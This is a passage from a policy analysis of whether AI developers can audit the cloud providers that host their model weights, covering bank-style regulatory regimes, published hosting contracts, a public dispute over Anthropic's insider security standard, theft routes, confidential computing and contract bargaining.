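Since 2022, a US rule has also required service providers to notify their bank customers as soon as possible about a security incident that has seriously disrupted their services to those banks for four hours or more, or is likely to. This duty is narrower than the UK's because it may not cover an intruder who copies a file without interrupting the service. A bank's contract may require the provider to report more.

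### The US position in 2026

In 2024, the UK regulators named the Act as the American counterpart to their own regime, which they designed to work alongside it. Their cooperation with the EU has so far gone further than their cooperation with the US. The Bank of England page, last updated in July 2026, lists an agreement with the EU's supervisory authorities on the oversight of CTPs, but none with a US agency.

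The Act lets regulators examine a provider but doesn't require them to, and it sets no interval between examinations. The agencies keep their reports confidential, so they may have examined Amazon since 2019 without any public news of it. For the same reason, nobody outside the agencies, the providers and their bank customers can judge how closely the US government watches cloud providers.

Sanctions are also less clear than in the EU or the UK. The agencies may issue orders to carry out the Act. Banking law also lets them fine an outside contractor in narrow circumstances, such as when the contractor knowingly or recklessly takes part in an unsafe practice that is likely to cause the bank a significant loss. A provider probably couldn't be fined for an honest mistake in its access controls. Regulators can more easily put pressure on the bank, which remains responsible for the work it outsources.

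The customer in the table below is a bank or another financial firm. The three regimes do not give AI developers, as cloud customers, a right to any of this information.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The Lead Overseer, with a joint team | The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA | The bank's federal regulator |
| What triggers it | The EU supervisory authorities designate the provider | The Treasury designates the provider | A bank buys a service that the Act covers |
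| What the customer learns | Risks that the provider has declined to address | Test results, an edited annual self-assessment and incident reports | The open part of the examination report, in confidence |
| Sanction | Daily fines for obstruction, public naming, and orders to banks to stop using a service | Binding directions, censure and restrictions on services, but no fines | Orders, fines in narrow circumstances, and pressure on the bank |

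## What is publicly known about AI developers' access to their cloud providers today?

AI developers disclose very little about what they may inspect at their cloud providers. The best public evidence is the *Master Services Agreement* between OpenAI and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. The agreement, which CoreWeave filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lets OpenAI test the security of CoreWeave's systems. Its main text gives OpenAI no right to enter a data center or question staff, but such a right could appear in the annex on security standards, which the filing leaves out.

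What a developer would need to inspect depends on how much of the system it already controls.

### Who controls the machines

An AI developer can rent machines and operate them itself. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is for "bare metal", meaning whole physical servers without a virtualization layer run by the provider. OpenAI is responsible for everything it installs on them. CoreWeave owns and maintains the equipment, and its technicians replace failed parts, so OpenAI still depends on people it doesn't employ. When the companies expanded their deal in September 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced that the new capacity would be used to train OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models.

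An AI developer may rent machines from a competitor. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centers. SpaceX trains its own AI model, Grok 5, at one of those sites, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).

A developer can also sell its model through a cloud provider's own service. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models to AWS customers, and AWS runs both the service and the machines. Google and Microsoft offer Claude in a similar way. The model's weights then sit in an environment the provider operates, and the developer's influence over their security depends largely on what the provider has agreed to.

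Finally, a developer can lease a data center. Anthropic has signed a twenty-year lease with the data center company TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts of capacity, due between late 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from a newsletter that analyzes company filings. A tenant usually decides who can enter its space and handle its machines, though this depends on the lease.

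| | Rented machines | The provider's own service | Leased data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI at CoreWeave | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic at TeraWulf |
| Who controls the building | The provider | The provider | Landlord and tenant, as the lease divides it |
| Who maintains the hardware | The provider | The provider | Usually the tenant or its contractor |
| Who runs the software that serves the model | The AI developer | The provider | Usually the AI developer |
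| What the developer would need a right to inspect | The building, the hardware and the technicians' work, plus any virtualization layer | All of it | Whatever the landlord keeps control of |

Some deals are hard to place in this table. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment site Augment, describes a financing of roughly $36 billion in which a special-purpose company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for data centers in several US states. One company could then own the chips, another own the building, and a third run the machines. OpenAI has a deal for 750 megawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Cerebras, which will host the equipment itself. The companies disclosed no terms when they announced the deal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026), so it wasn't clear how they would divide control.

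### What OpenAI may do at CoreWeave

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement with CoreWeave recognizes a right to "Customer Security Testing", which includes scanning CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses and trying to get past their security. The right also covers equipment that CoreWeave's subcontractors use to provide the service. OpenAI must give CoreWeave the results promptly and take reasonable care not to cause a security incident. If a test interrupts the service, the interruption doesn't count against CoreWeave's uptime.

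The testing clause in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is in one respect better than the pooled penetration test that Google offers EU banks, because it doesn't require OpenAI to give notice, agree on a scope or use an outside tester. But the annexes take precedence over the main text if they conflict, so they may narrow this right.

A penetration test also can't replace an audit. It might show that an outsider can break into a server, but not whether CoreWeave vets its technicians or removes their access when they leave. OpenAI would need records and interviews to check those things, and the main text gives it neither. It can only make reasonable requests for information about the security standards CoreWeave uses.

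Those standards must be at least as rigorous as the ones CoreWeave applies to its own data, and as the industry standards for similar services, such as SOC 2 and ISO. CoreWeave must also meet the minimum standards in Exhibit E, the annex missing from the filing. References elsewhere in the contract show that Exhibit E contains more than technical specifications. For example, it lets OpenAI ask for the service to be suspended and governs how CoreWeave deletes data. An audit clause would fit beside these terms, but the filing doesn't show whether there is one.

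OpenAI can also pay for stricter security. The contract treats a request for higher standards as a request for a new feature, which CoreWeave must provide unless doing so is technically or commercially impracticable. The two companies must then sign an order with a price based on CoreWeave's costs plus a margin. OpenAI could presumably use this clause to ask for cameras or tamper-resistant access logs.

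The contract's definition of a security incident suits model weights fairly well. It covers any loss of OpenAI's confidential information or unauthorized access to it, whatever the cause, so it would include a thief copying a file without interrupting the service. CoreWeave must then notify OpenAI "without undue delay", preserve the evidence and cooperate fully in the investigation. The public copy omits the exact deadline for this notice, but it shows that OpenAI has 72 hours to notify CoreWeave. OpenAI needs this clause because the UK's duty to warn customers protects only financial firms.

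The definition doesn't mention unauthorized entry to CoreWeave's own facilities, though. It does cover unauthorized entry to a subcontractor's facility, even if the intruder reaches no data, provided the facility is associated with OpenAI's confidential information. If CoreWeave found a stranger in one of its data halls and had no sign that anyone had reached OpenAI's data, it could argue that it had no duty to report the intrusion.

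CoreWeave's liability under its contract with OpenAI is much greater than AWS's under its standard terms, which cap damages at a year's fees. The OpenAI contract sets no cap on liability for a breach of confidentiality, but it caps liability for a breach of the security standards at an amount that CoreWeave removed from the public copy. If someone stole model weights through a badly secured server, OpenAI would probably argue that CoreWeave had breached confidentiality and that no cap applied, while CoreWeave would argue that it had breached only the security standards and that its liability was capped.

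This contract may not cover all of OpenAI's capacity at CoreWeave. A loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha refers to a separate master services agreement between the two companies, dated 7 March 2025 and later amended.

### How Meta's contract compares

CoreWeave also filed its December 2023 contract with Meta, which trains its own AI models. The *Master Services Agreement* gives Meta weaker rights than OpenAI has on data access and security testing, but stronger rights on some other points, such as approving subcontractors.

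| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When CoreWeave may access the customer's data | When the law compels it | Also when necessary to provide the service |
| Security testing by the customer | Allowed, with conditions | Not mentioned in the main text |
| Information about security | On reasonable request | On reasonable request, with a sanction for refusing |
| Notice of an incident | "Without undue delay", deadline removed | "Immediately", deadline removed |
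| Use of subcontractors | OpenAI must approve them for core parts of the service | Meta must approve all of them |
| Liability for weak security | Capped, amount removed | Capped, amount removed |
| Annex on security standards | Listed, but text not in the filing | Listed, but text not in the filing |

Meta's contract includes an unusual sanction that lets Meta limit or end CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave doesn't reasonably cooperate with requests for information about its security practices. This could work well against a supplier that handles copies of a few files, but it is harder to use against a company that owns the machines that store the data, because Meta would have to move its data elsewhere.

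Meta's contract also provides that a breach of the security section is not a breach of confidentiality, so the cap applies. OpenAI's contract leaves this point open to argument.

### Contracts that outsiders cannot read

SpaceX's prospectus summarizes its agreements with Anthropic. The passage that Willison quotes covers the sites, the price, the duration and the notice period for ending the deal, but not security. On 29 May 2026 the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which suggests that SpaceX hadn't filed it by then. US rules generally let a company leave an ordinary business contract out of its filings unless the company's business substantially depends on that contract. Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month would come to about $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025.

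The same rule may help explain why the biggest deals are the least visible. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* identifies the deals with Google and Amazon as Anthropic's two largest. Google's reportedly covers up to a million chips, and Amazon's is reportedly worth nearly $100 billion. Both appeared in the suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals. CoreWeave is much smaller, so a single customer matters far more to it. The published contracts are therefore unrepresentative, and Amazon and Google may have agreed to different terms.

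An AI developer could have an audit right even if none has been published. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, even the contract's existence is confidential, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file it with the SEC. A developer with strong inspection rights at Amazon might well be forbidden to mention them.

### What Anthropic requires of its partners

AI developers' safety policies are another source of evidence. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger protections to more capable models. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, required the company to document how its models would meet the standard even in "a third-party partner's environment".

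The standard also called for plans to audit Anthropic's security, including tests of a sample of its controls and attacks by independent experts. Read literally, the two requirements together meant Anthropic had to document how it would meet the audit requirement for models on a partner's machines. This duty to document is weaker than a promise that Anthropic's auditors can enter an Amazon data center.

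Anthropic responded publicly to the requirement on partners by listing the controls they must have. These include insider protections, access logs, multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, separation from other systems, penetration testing, and approval before anyone gets access to a model deployment. The list is sensible, but Anthropic didn't explain how it checks that partners comply or say whether it has ever found one that didn't.

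### The dispute over the ASL-3 standard

Later in 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking this standard. The argument in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) runs as follows:

1. The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, and its list of attackers includes corporate espionage teams.
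2. Claude is available in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. The weights must therefore be in many of these companies' ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice.
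4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine. Anthropic itself had published a paper on the protections needed to prevent this, and most of them were not standard practice in data centers.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised something it probably couldn't deliver, but he didn't consider its choice especially reckless.

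Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that a change to the policy on 14 May 2025 dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record.

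That change had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. The policy defined them as insiders who have access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued that this put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at the current level of AI capability. For models at that level, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists or small groups.

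Part of the disagreement is about what "insider" means. Habryka took it to mean people who work for Anthropic, perhaps including contractors. Karnofsky thought it naturally included people at other companies with authorized access, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The policy's wording somewhat favors Habryka's reading, because the footnote defining the two types of insider is attached to the words "internal employees". But Karnofsky's reading is common in security work, where "insider" often means anyone trusted with access.

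Habryka estimated that the broader reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the standard's protection, where he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka objected that authorization doesn't matter, because a thief only needs to be able to reach the machines. Karnofsky later said that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems that process them. He guessed that people who could only log in to those machines would find it quite difficult to copy the weights, but he wasn't confident of this.

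An auditor with the right access could have answered some of these questions. A list of the provider's employees who could reach the machines would have replaced Habryka's and Clinton's estimates. A test on one machine could have shown whether a technician could read its memory. But no inspection result was public, so readers had to choose between Habryka's inferences and Clinton's assurance. Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in the data centers or access logs that the provider couldn't alter, but he didn't know. Anthropic may have had good evidence that it wasn't free to share.

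One commenter pointed to a review of AWS's Nitro virtualization system by the security firm NCC Group, which found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's claim that its own staff have no way to access customers' data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The review is useful evidence about Amazon, but it covered the design of one provider's system, not the actual machines that held Claude, many of which belonged to other companies.

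### What changed in 2026

Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for major computing providers, use a word other than "insider", or at least define the term clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

Anthropic updated the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about the company's commitments, describes the update only as reflecting the company's current understanding of AI and how to reduce catastrophic risk. The description doesn't mention insiders or cloud providers' staff, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic resolved the ambiguity.

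Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also covers the protection of model weights. Anthropic published it in December 2025 to meet the requirements of SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so commitments in the compliance framework may be harder for Anthropic to abandon than those in the policy.

The hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, also states that any vendor storing or hosting Anthropic's data or infrastructure must accept extra security terms in its contract, including "undergoing independent security audits" and holding recognized certifications. This is the clearest public evidence that Anthropic's hosting contracts address audits. But the hub doesn't specify who chooses the auditor or whether Anthropic can set the audit's scope. AWS could argue that it already meets both requirements with the SOC 2 report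 and ISO 27001 certificate it shows every other customer.

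## Would a bank-style audit protect model weights?

A bank-style audit would help protect model weights, mainly by finding careless routines at the cloud provider, such as accounts that stay open after an employee leaves. It would probably not catch a theft, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once and auditors examine a small sample of the activity on the provider's machines. Continuous technical checks can fill some of the gaps, but even the best of them fails if someone tampers with the hardware, so it works better when somebody also inspects the building.

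### Outages and thefts

A provider can rehearse an outage by switching off a data center, measuring how long the service takes to recover, and trying to do better the next year. If recovery takes six hours and the target was two, its customers know how far it fell short.

Secrecy is harder to measure. A provider that has never noticed a theft may have excellent security, or it may have missed one.

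Continuity and security can also conflict. A good continuity plan keeps backup copies in several places, but every extra copy of the weights is another target. RAND (2024), a US research organization, warns in a study of securing model weights that a thief can take a badly protected copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. An auditor using a bank's checklist might praise a provider for its many backups. An auditor for an AI developer should instead check how many copies exist, who can read them, and how quickly data can leave the building.

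### How weights could leave a provider

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and attackers have already used most of them against other targets. The table covers five routes that run through a cloud provider.

| Route | What an audit could verify | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue employee | Background checks, approval by a second person, and prompt removal of access | An employee who misuses properly approved access |
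| Stolen administrator credentials | Hardware security keys for logins, regular replacement of secret keys, and alerts about unusual logins | A thief who logs in with valid credentials and behaves like their owner |
| A flaw in the layer that separates customers | How fast the provider installs fixes, and who reviews its code | A flaw that nobody has found yet |
| Physical access | Locks, cameras, visitor records, and destruction of old drives | A device that someone attaches after the auditors leave |
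| An order from management | Whether one executive can approve access alone or alter the logs | A secret order carried out by people who control the evidence |

An audit is probably most useful against rogue employees, whom the experts RAND interviewed generally considered a significant risk. Suppose 400 of a provider's employees can log in to machines that hold weights, but only 40 need to. An auditor who discovers this gives the AI developer a strong argument for revoking the other 360 employees' access. The audit can't show whether any of the remaining 40 is dishonest, but the provider would then have far fewer people to watch.

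Audits protect less well against unknown flaws. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) that became public in January 2024. It let a malicious program read private data in the chip's memory, which could include model weights. An auditor who visited a month earlier and found every available fix installed would have had no reason to report a problem. A developer that rents whole servers, as OpenAI does from CoreWeave, faces less risk from this kind of flaw because other customers' programs don't run on the same machine.

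Theft of model weights on management's orders is the hardest case for an audit. Auditors depend on the provider for records, escorts and interviews, so a few people acting for a senior executive could give them a consistent but false account. An audit helps most beforehand, by establishing how many people would have to cooperate in such a theft.

### What a sample can find

Suppose a provider approves 10,000 access requests in a year, and 5% of the approvals are defective, for example because the manager never read the request. An auditor picks 59 approvals at random. Each has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95 to the power 59, or just under 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one defective approval, which would justify a closer look.

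Now suppose every approval is in order, but one of the 10,000 led to a theft. A random sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including that one. Even then, the auditor might not recognize it, since the thief's paperwork would look like everyone else's.

| Bad events among 10,000 | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | About 294 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

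A clean sample also gives only limited assurance. If all 59 sampled approvals are sound, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all approvals are defective, but several hundred could still be defective.

But auditors don't have to sample at random. They can run a program over all 10,000 records to look for large transfers, logins at odd hours, or people who approved their own requests. This makes them much more likely to catch a clumsy thief. It doesn't help if the theft left no record, and an annual search could find the theft eleven months late. An AI developer would want to run the program every day, which would make it a monitoring system rather than an audit.

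### The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people who used Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, explains how they did it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

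The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys, secret codes that its systems use to confirm a user's identity. It let them forge proof that they were legitimate users. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But its staff replaced these keys by hand, and they stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for business and government accounts too.

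Microsoft had thus avoided further outages but left its key less secure, and customers could learn little about the risk from its official approvals. FedRAMP, the US government's program for vetting cloud services, had authorized the government service that the hackers entered, according to ProPublica. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the government's compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". A provider could therefore meet the requirements and still rely on a seven-year-old key. The finding concerns government rules rather than SOC 2 reports, but any certification can miss a weakness that its criteria don't cover.

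A bank's auditors could have found the old key by asking for a list of active signing keys and their creation dates. They wouldn't have needed a lucky sample, because Microsoft had stopped rotating its consumer signing keys entirely. But the key belonged to the consumer login system, and a bank's audit right covers the services it buys, so Microsoft might have called the request out of scope. The auditors would almost certainly have missed the other flaw, which Microsoft didn't know about. Outsiders can't tell whether any bank had asked about the key.

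The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion about a month after the first known break-in. An alert it had written itself picked up unusual activity in a log of who opened which mailbox. Microsoft gave that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft's own logs were too incomplete to show how the hackers got the key. The company drew up 46 hypotheses but still had no answer nine months later.

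The Board recommended that cloud providers record all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and give customers these logs at no extra charge. It also wanted providers to log access to signing keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. An AI developer could use such logs to detect a theft within days and to help explain it.

Better standards would not be enough if assessors couldn't see the system. ProPublica reported in 2026 that two assessment firms Microsoft had hired to review another of its government services privately told FedRAMP that they struggled to get the information they needed. One of the firms, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Microsoft says it always responded to requests. FedRAMP's own staff spent 480 hours on the review without getting the encryption diagrams they wanted.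 FedRAMP authorized the service anyway in December 2024, largely because government agencies were already using it. An AI developer that couldn't easily leave its provider might make the same compromise.

### Checks that run all the time

AI developers can use technical checks that don't depend on an auditor's visit, such as holding the encryption keys themselves. The developer encrypts the weights before storing them with the provider and keeps the key on hardware that the provider doesn't control. Anyone who copies the stored file, or a forgotten backup of it, gets only scrambled data. Each machine must request the key from the developer to load the model, so the developer can refuse a suspicious request. This protection ends once the machine has the key and decrypts the weights.

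A tamper-evident log reveals changes to the record of who did what. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes or deletes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The developer regularly saves the latest code outside the provider's systems, so the provider can't rewrite the whole log undetected. But as with Google's Access Transparency, the developer still has to trust the system to record everything, and a technician who opens a server's case may leave no entry.

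Confidential computing protects the weights while the chip is using them. It runs the model in a part of the hardware that the provider's own administrators cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of Nvidia's chips. With a developer-held key added, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The server's main processor encrypts the memory of the developer's virtual machine, using keys that the virtualization layer never has.
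2. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts data that travels between the processor and the GPU or from one GPU to another.
3. The hardware measures the software that it loaded at launch and signs the result. The developer can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The developer compares the measurement with the software it expected, and releases the key to the weights only if they match.

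The third and fourth steps are called remote attestation. If a rogue administrator replaced the developer's software with a version that copied the weights, the measurement would change and the developer would withhold the key. Attestation can check the software every time a machine starts, whereas an auditor who visits in March can't tell what the machine will run in July.

Attestation identifies which software is running but doesn't show that it is safe. If the developer's own program has a security hole, the measurement will still match the expected value.

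### The limits of remote attestation

The protection doesn't yet cover every chip. On Nvidia's older H100, neither the GPU's memory nor the links between GPUs are encrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation encrypts both, but in September 2025 no cloud provider was offering it in protected mode. Some AI developers also use chips designed by Google or Amazon, and would need separate evidence about those.

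Outsiders also find it hard to judge how good the protection is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, reports that a lack of transparency makes it hard to evaluate whether the design can withstand attacks.

The most serious known weakness is vulnerability to physical attack. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected environments in Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that the attack requires physical access to the server, but the equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers extracted secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected machine look protected, and could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs.

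Software updates are unlikely to stop these physical attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, reports that Intel and AMD consider them out of scope and that AMD planned no firmware update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that customers must still trust cloud providers to secure the hardware against physical attacks.

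Attestation shows which software a machine is running, but only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. A site inspection is useful because an auditor can check who has been near the hardware by comparing door records with camera footage and repair orders. If a server left its rack for three hours and there is no repair order for it, the developer can stop sending it keys.

The combination makes theft considerably harder for a remote hacker or a lone administrator. It is less effective against the provider's management, which controls the building and could arrange access between inspections. Cameras that send footage directly to the developer would help, because managers would then have to disable them or explain what they showed.

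### How far this goes on RAND's scale

RAND groups security measures into five levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. RAND doesn't match the levels with types of audit, so the last column below is a rough judgment.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures | Suitable evidence about a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and access logs | A certification report |
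| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no specific target | Guarded data centers, logged visits, and reviews of suppliers' security | A certification report that covers the right sites |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people, and sweeps for unauthorized devices | A full audit with site visits and penetration tests |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, and logs protected by hardware | Attestation and continuous logs, as well as site visits |
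| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervised access for everyone | Probably all of these, with government help |

An audit can show which measures a provider is missing, though it doesn't raise the provider's security level by itself. This matters from SL3 upward, where RAND expects suppliers' security to match the AI developer's own. A developer can't credibly claim SL3 for weights on rented machines if it doesn't know how well the provider protects them.

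Strong measures in one area don't make up for weak ones in another. A data center with excellent attestation and careless guards would fall short of SL4, since a state could send someone to the building. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is less demanding than SL4 because it doesn't aim to stop state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements meant to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. Developers would keep weights in isolated areas, each inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy, which would give the developer time to notice. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits, and some thought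 the limits would do little for security while severely hampering legitimate use.

The draft also calls for AI chips that resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not meet its requirements, partly because they rely on the main processor for some of their protection. New chips and buildings take years to design, so a developer that wants SL5 has to raise these requirements before the provider builds the data center, rather than in an audit after it opens.

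### Would the auditors themselves be a risk?

Amazon's security argument against customer visits applies to auditors too, and RAND's list of attack routes includes vendors with access to sensitive information. An audit report could also help a thief if it described weaknesses that the provider hadn't yet fixed.

Auditors might also learn secrets other than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques behind an AI model. An auditor who later worked for a competitor could bring that knowledge with them.

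But auditors don't need to see the weights, or the developer's research, to do their job. They can check approvals by reading the approval records, and they can confirm that a file is encrypted without decrypting it. Attestation reports can verify a protected system without exposing its contents, as *EnclaveX* (2026) points out. Several precautions would reduce the remaining risk:

- One vetted team audits on behalf of several AI developers, so that fewer strangers enter the building.
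- The auditors agree not to work for a competitor for a set period.
- They leave their phones, laptops and storage devices outside.
- They read sensitive records on the provider's screens and take away only their findings.
- The provider repairs serious weaknesses before the findings circulate more widely.
- Staff escort the auditors at all times and log what they do. Thiergart and colleagues would require this for everyone without the highest internal clearance, including vendors.

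These precautions would make auditing harder, because auditors who can't take documents away would face the same difficulty as the Federal Reserve's examiners at Amazon in 2019. An AI developer could reasonably accept that restriction for network diagrams but insist on copies of ordinary policies.

An audit would probably add little to the risk from existing access. Ten escorted auditors would add at most 0.5% to the 2,000 to 3,000 insiders in Habryka's estimate, and they would never be alone with a machine. If the auditors found a dozen employees with unnecessary access and the provider removed it, fewer people could reach the weights than before the audit.

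## Could AI developers obtain such rights by bargaining?

An AI developer that negotiates hard before signing could probably get an audit right from most cloud providers, but it would have more trouble getting a useful remedy if the provider fails the audit. The largest AI developers spend far more than ordinary customers, but they are short of chips, and Anthropic has already committed to one provider for ten years.

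Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to tell investors about its computing contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits to the prospectus. They include financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, but no cloud hosting contract, so outsiders can't see any audit rights Anthropic may already have.

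### What Anthropic owes its providers

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October and was amended on 2 and 10 November. The table shows the minimum amounts the company has promised three hyperscalers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) took these figures from the first amendment.

| Provider | Signed | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
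|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026, amended through October | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | April 2026 | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes this money "regardless of actual usage", as Zinner explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the provider seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement covering capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered.

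The agreements with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that rents chips to Anthropic, are much easier to leave. They are worth up to $120.5 billion and run into 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the lock-in periods end in January and March 2027.

Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports "at least $389.9 billion" for Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. That equals the three minimums in the October prospectus plus the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, most of which Anthropic could avoid by canceling. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) uses the total from the 10 November amendment, which also includes leases. The minimums matter most for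 bargaining because Anthropic has to pay them even if it is unhappy with a provider's security.

### What gives an AI developer strength

Large orders help most in bargaining with smaller providers. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026), the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments equals 63% of revenue at SpaceX and 39% at Akamai, a much smaller cloud company than the hyperscalers, but only 4.1% at Alphabet, 2.1% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon.

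Amazon's figure is so low partly because of its huge retail business. Anthropic's $110 billion equals about 19% of AWS's unfilled orders at the end of September, according to Sean, so AWS's managers have good reason to keep Anthropic happy.

An audit would cost very little compared with these contracts. Microsoft charges EU banks $4,000 a day for each employee's time. At that rate, ten specialists working for fifty days would cost $2 million, about 0.03% of what Anthropic will pay Microsoft in an average year. The hyperscalers also already have contract terms and staff for bank audits, so they are more likely to object to the precedent than to the expense or effort. Other large customers might ask for the same right.

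Anthropic also has several suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that the company uses to divide its work among providers and types of chip. Anthropic could send its most sensitive models to the providers that accept an audit. It would still owe the others the same minimum, but they would have to consider its preference for audits when competing for its next order.

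The hyperscalers also want to sell Claude to their own customers. It was the first frontier model available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to an Anthropic announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic could withhold a new model from a provider's own service until an auditor had tested the systems that would run it. The provider might believe a threat to delay the launch by a few weeks, but Anthropic would also lose sales if the delay were long.

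Amazon's investment in Anthropic gives it another reason to cooperate. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued the investment at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. A theft of Claude's weights could therefore cost Amazon more as an investor than as a supplier.

### What weakens its position

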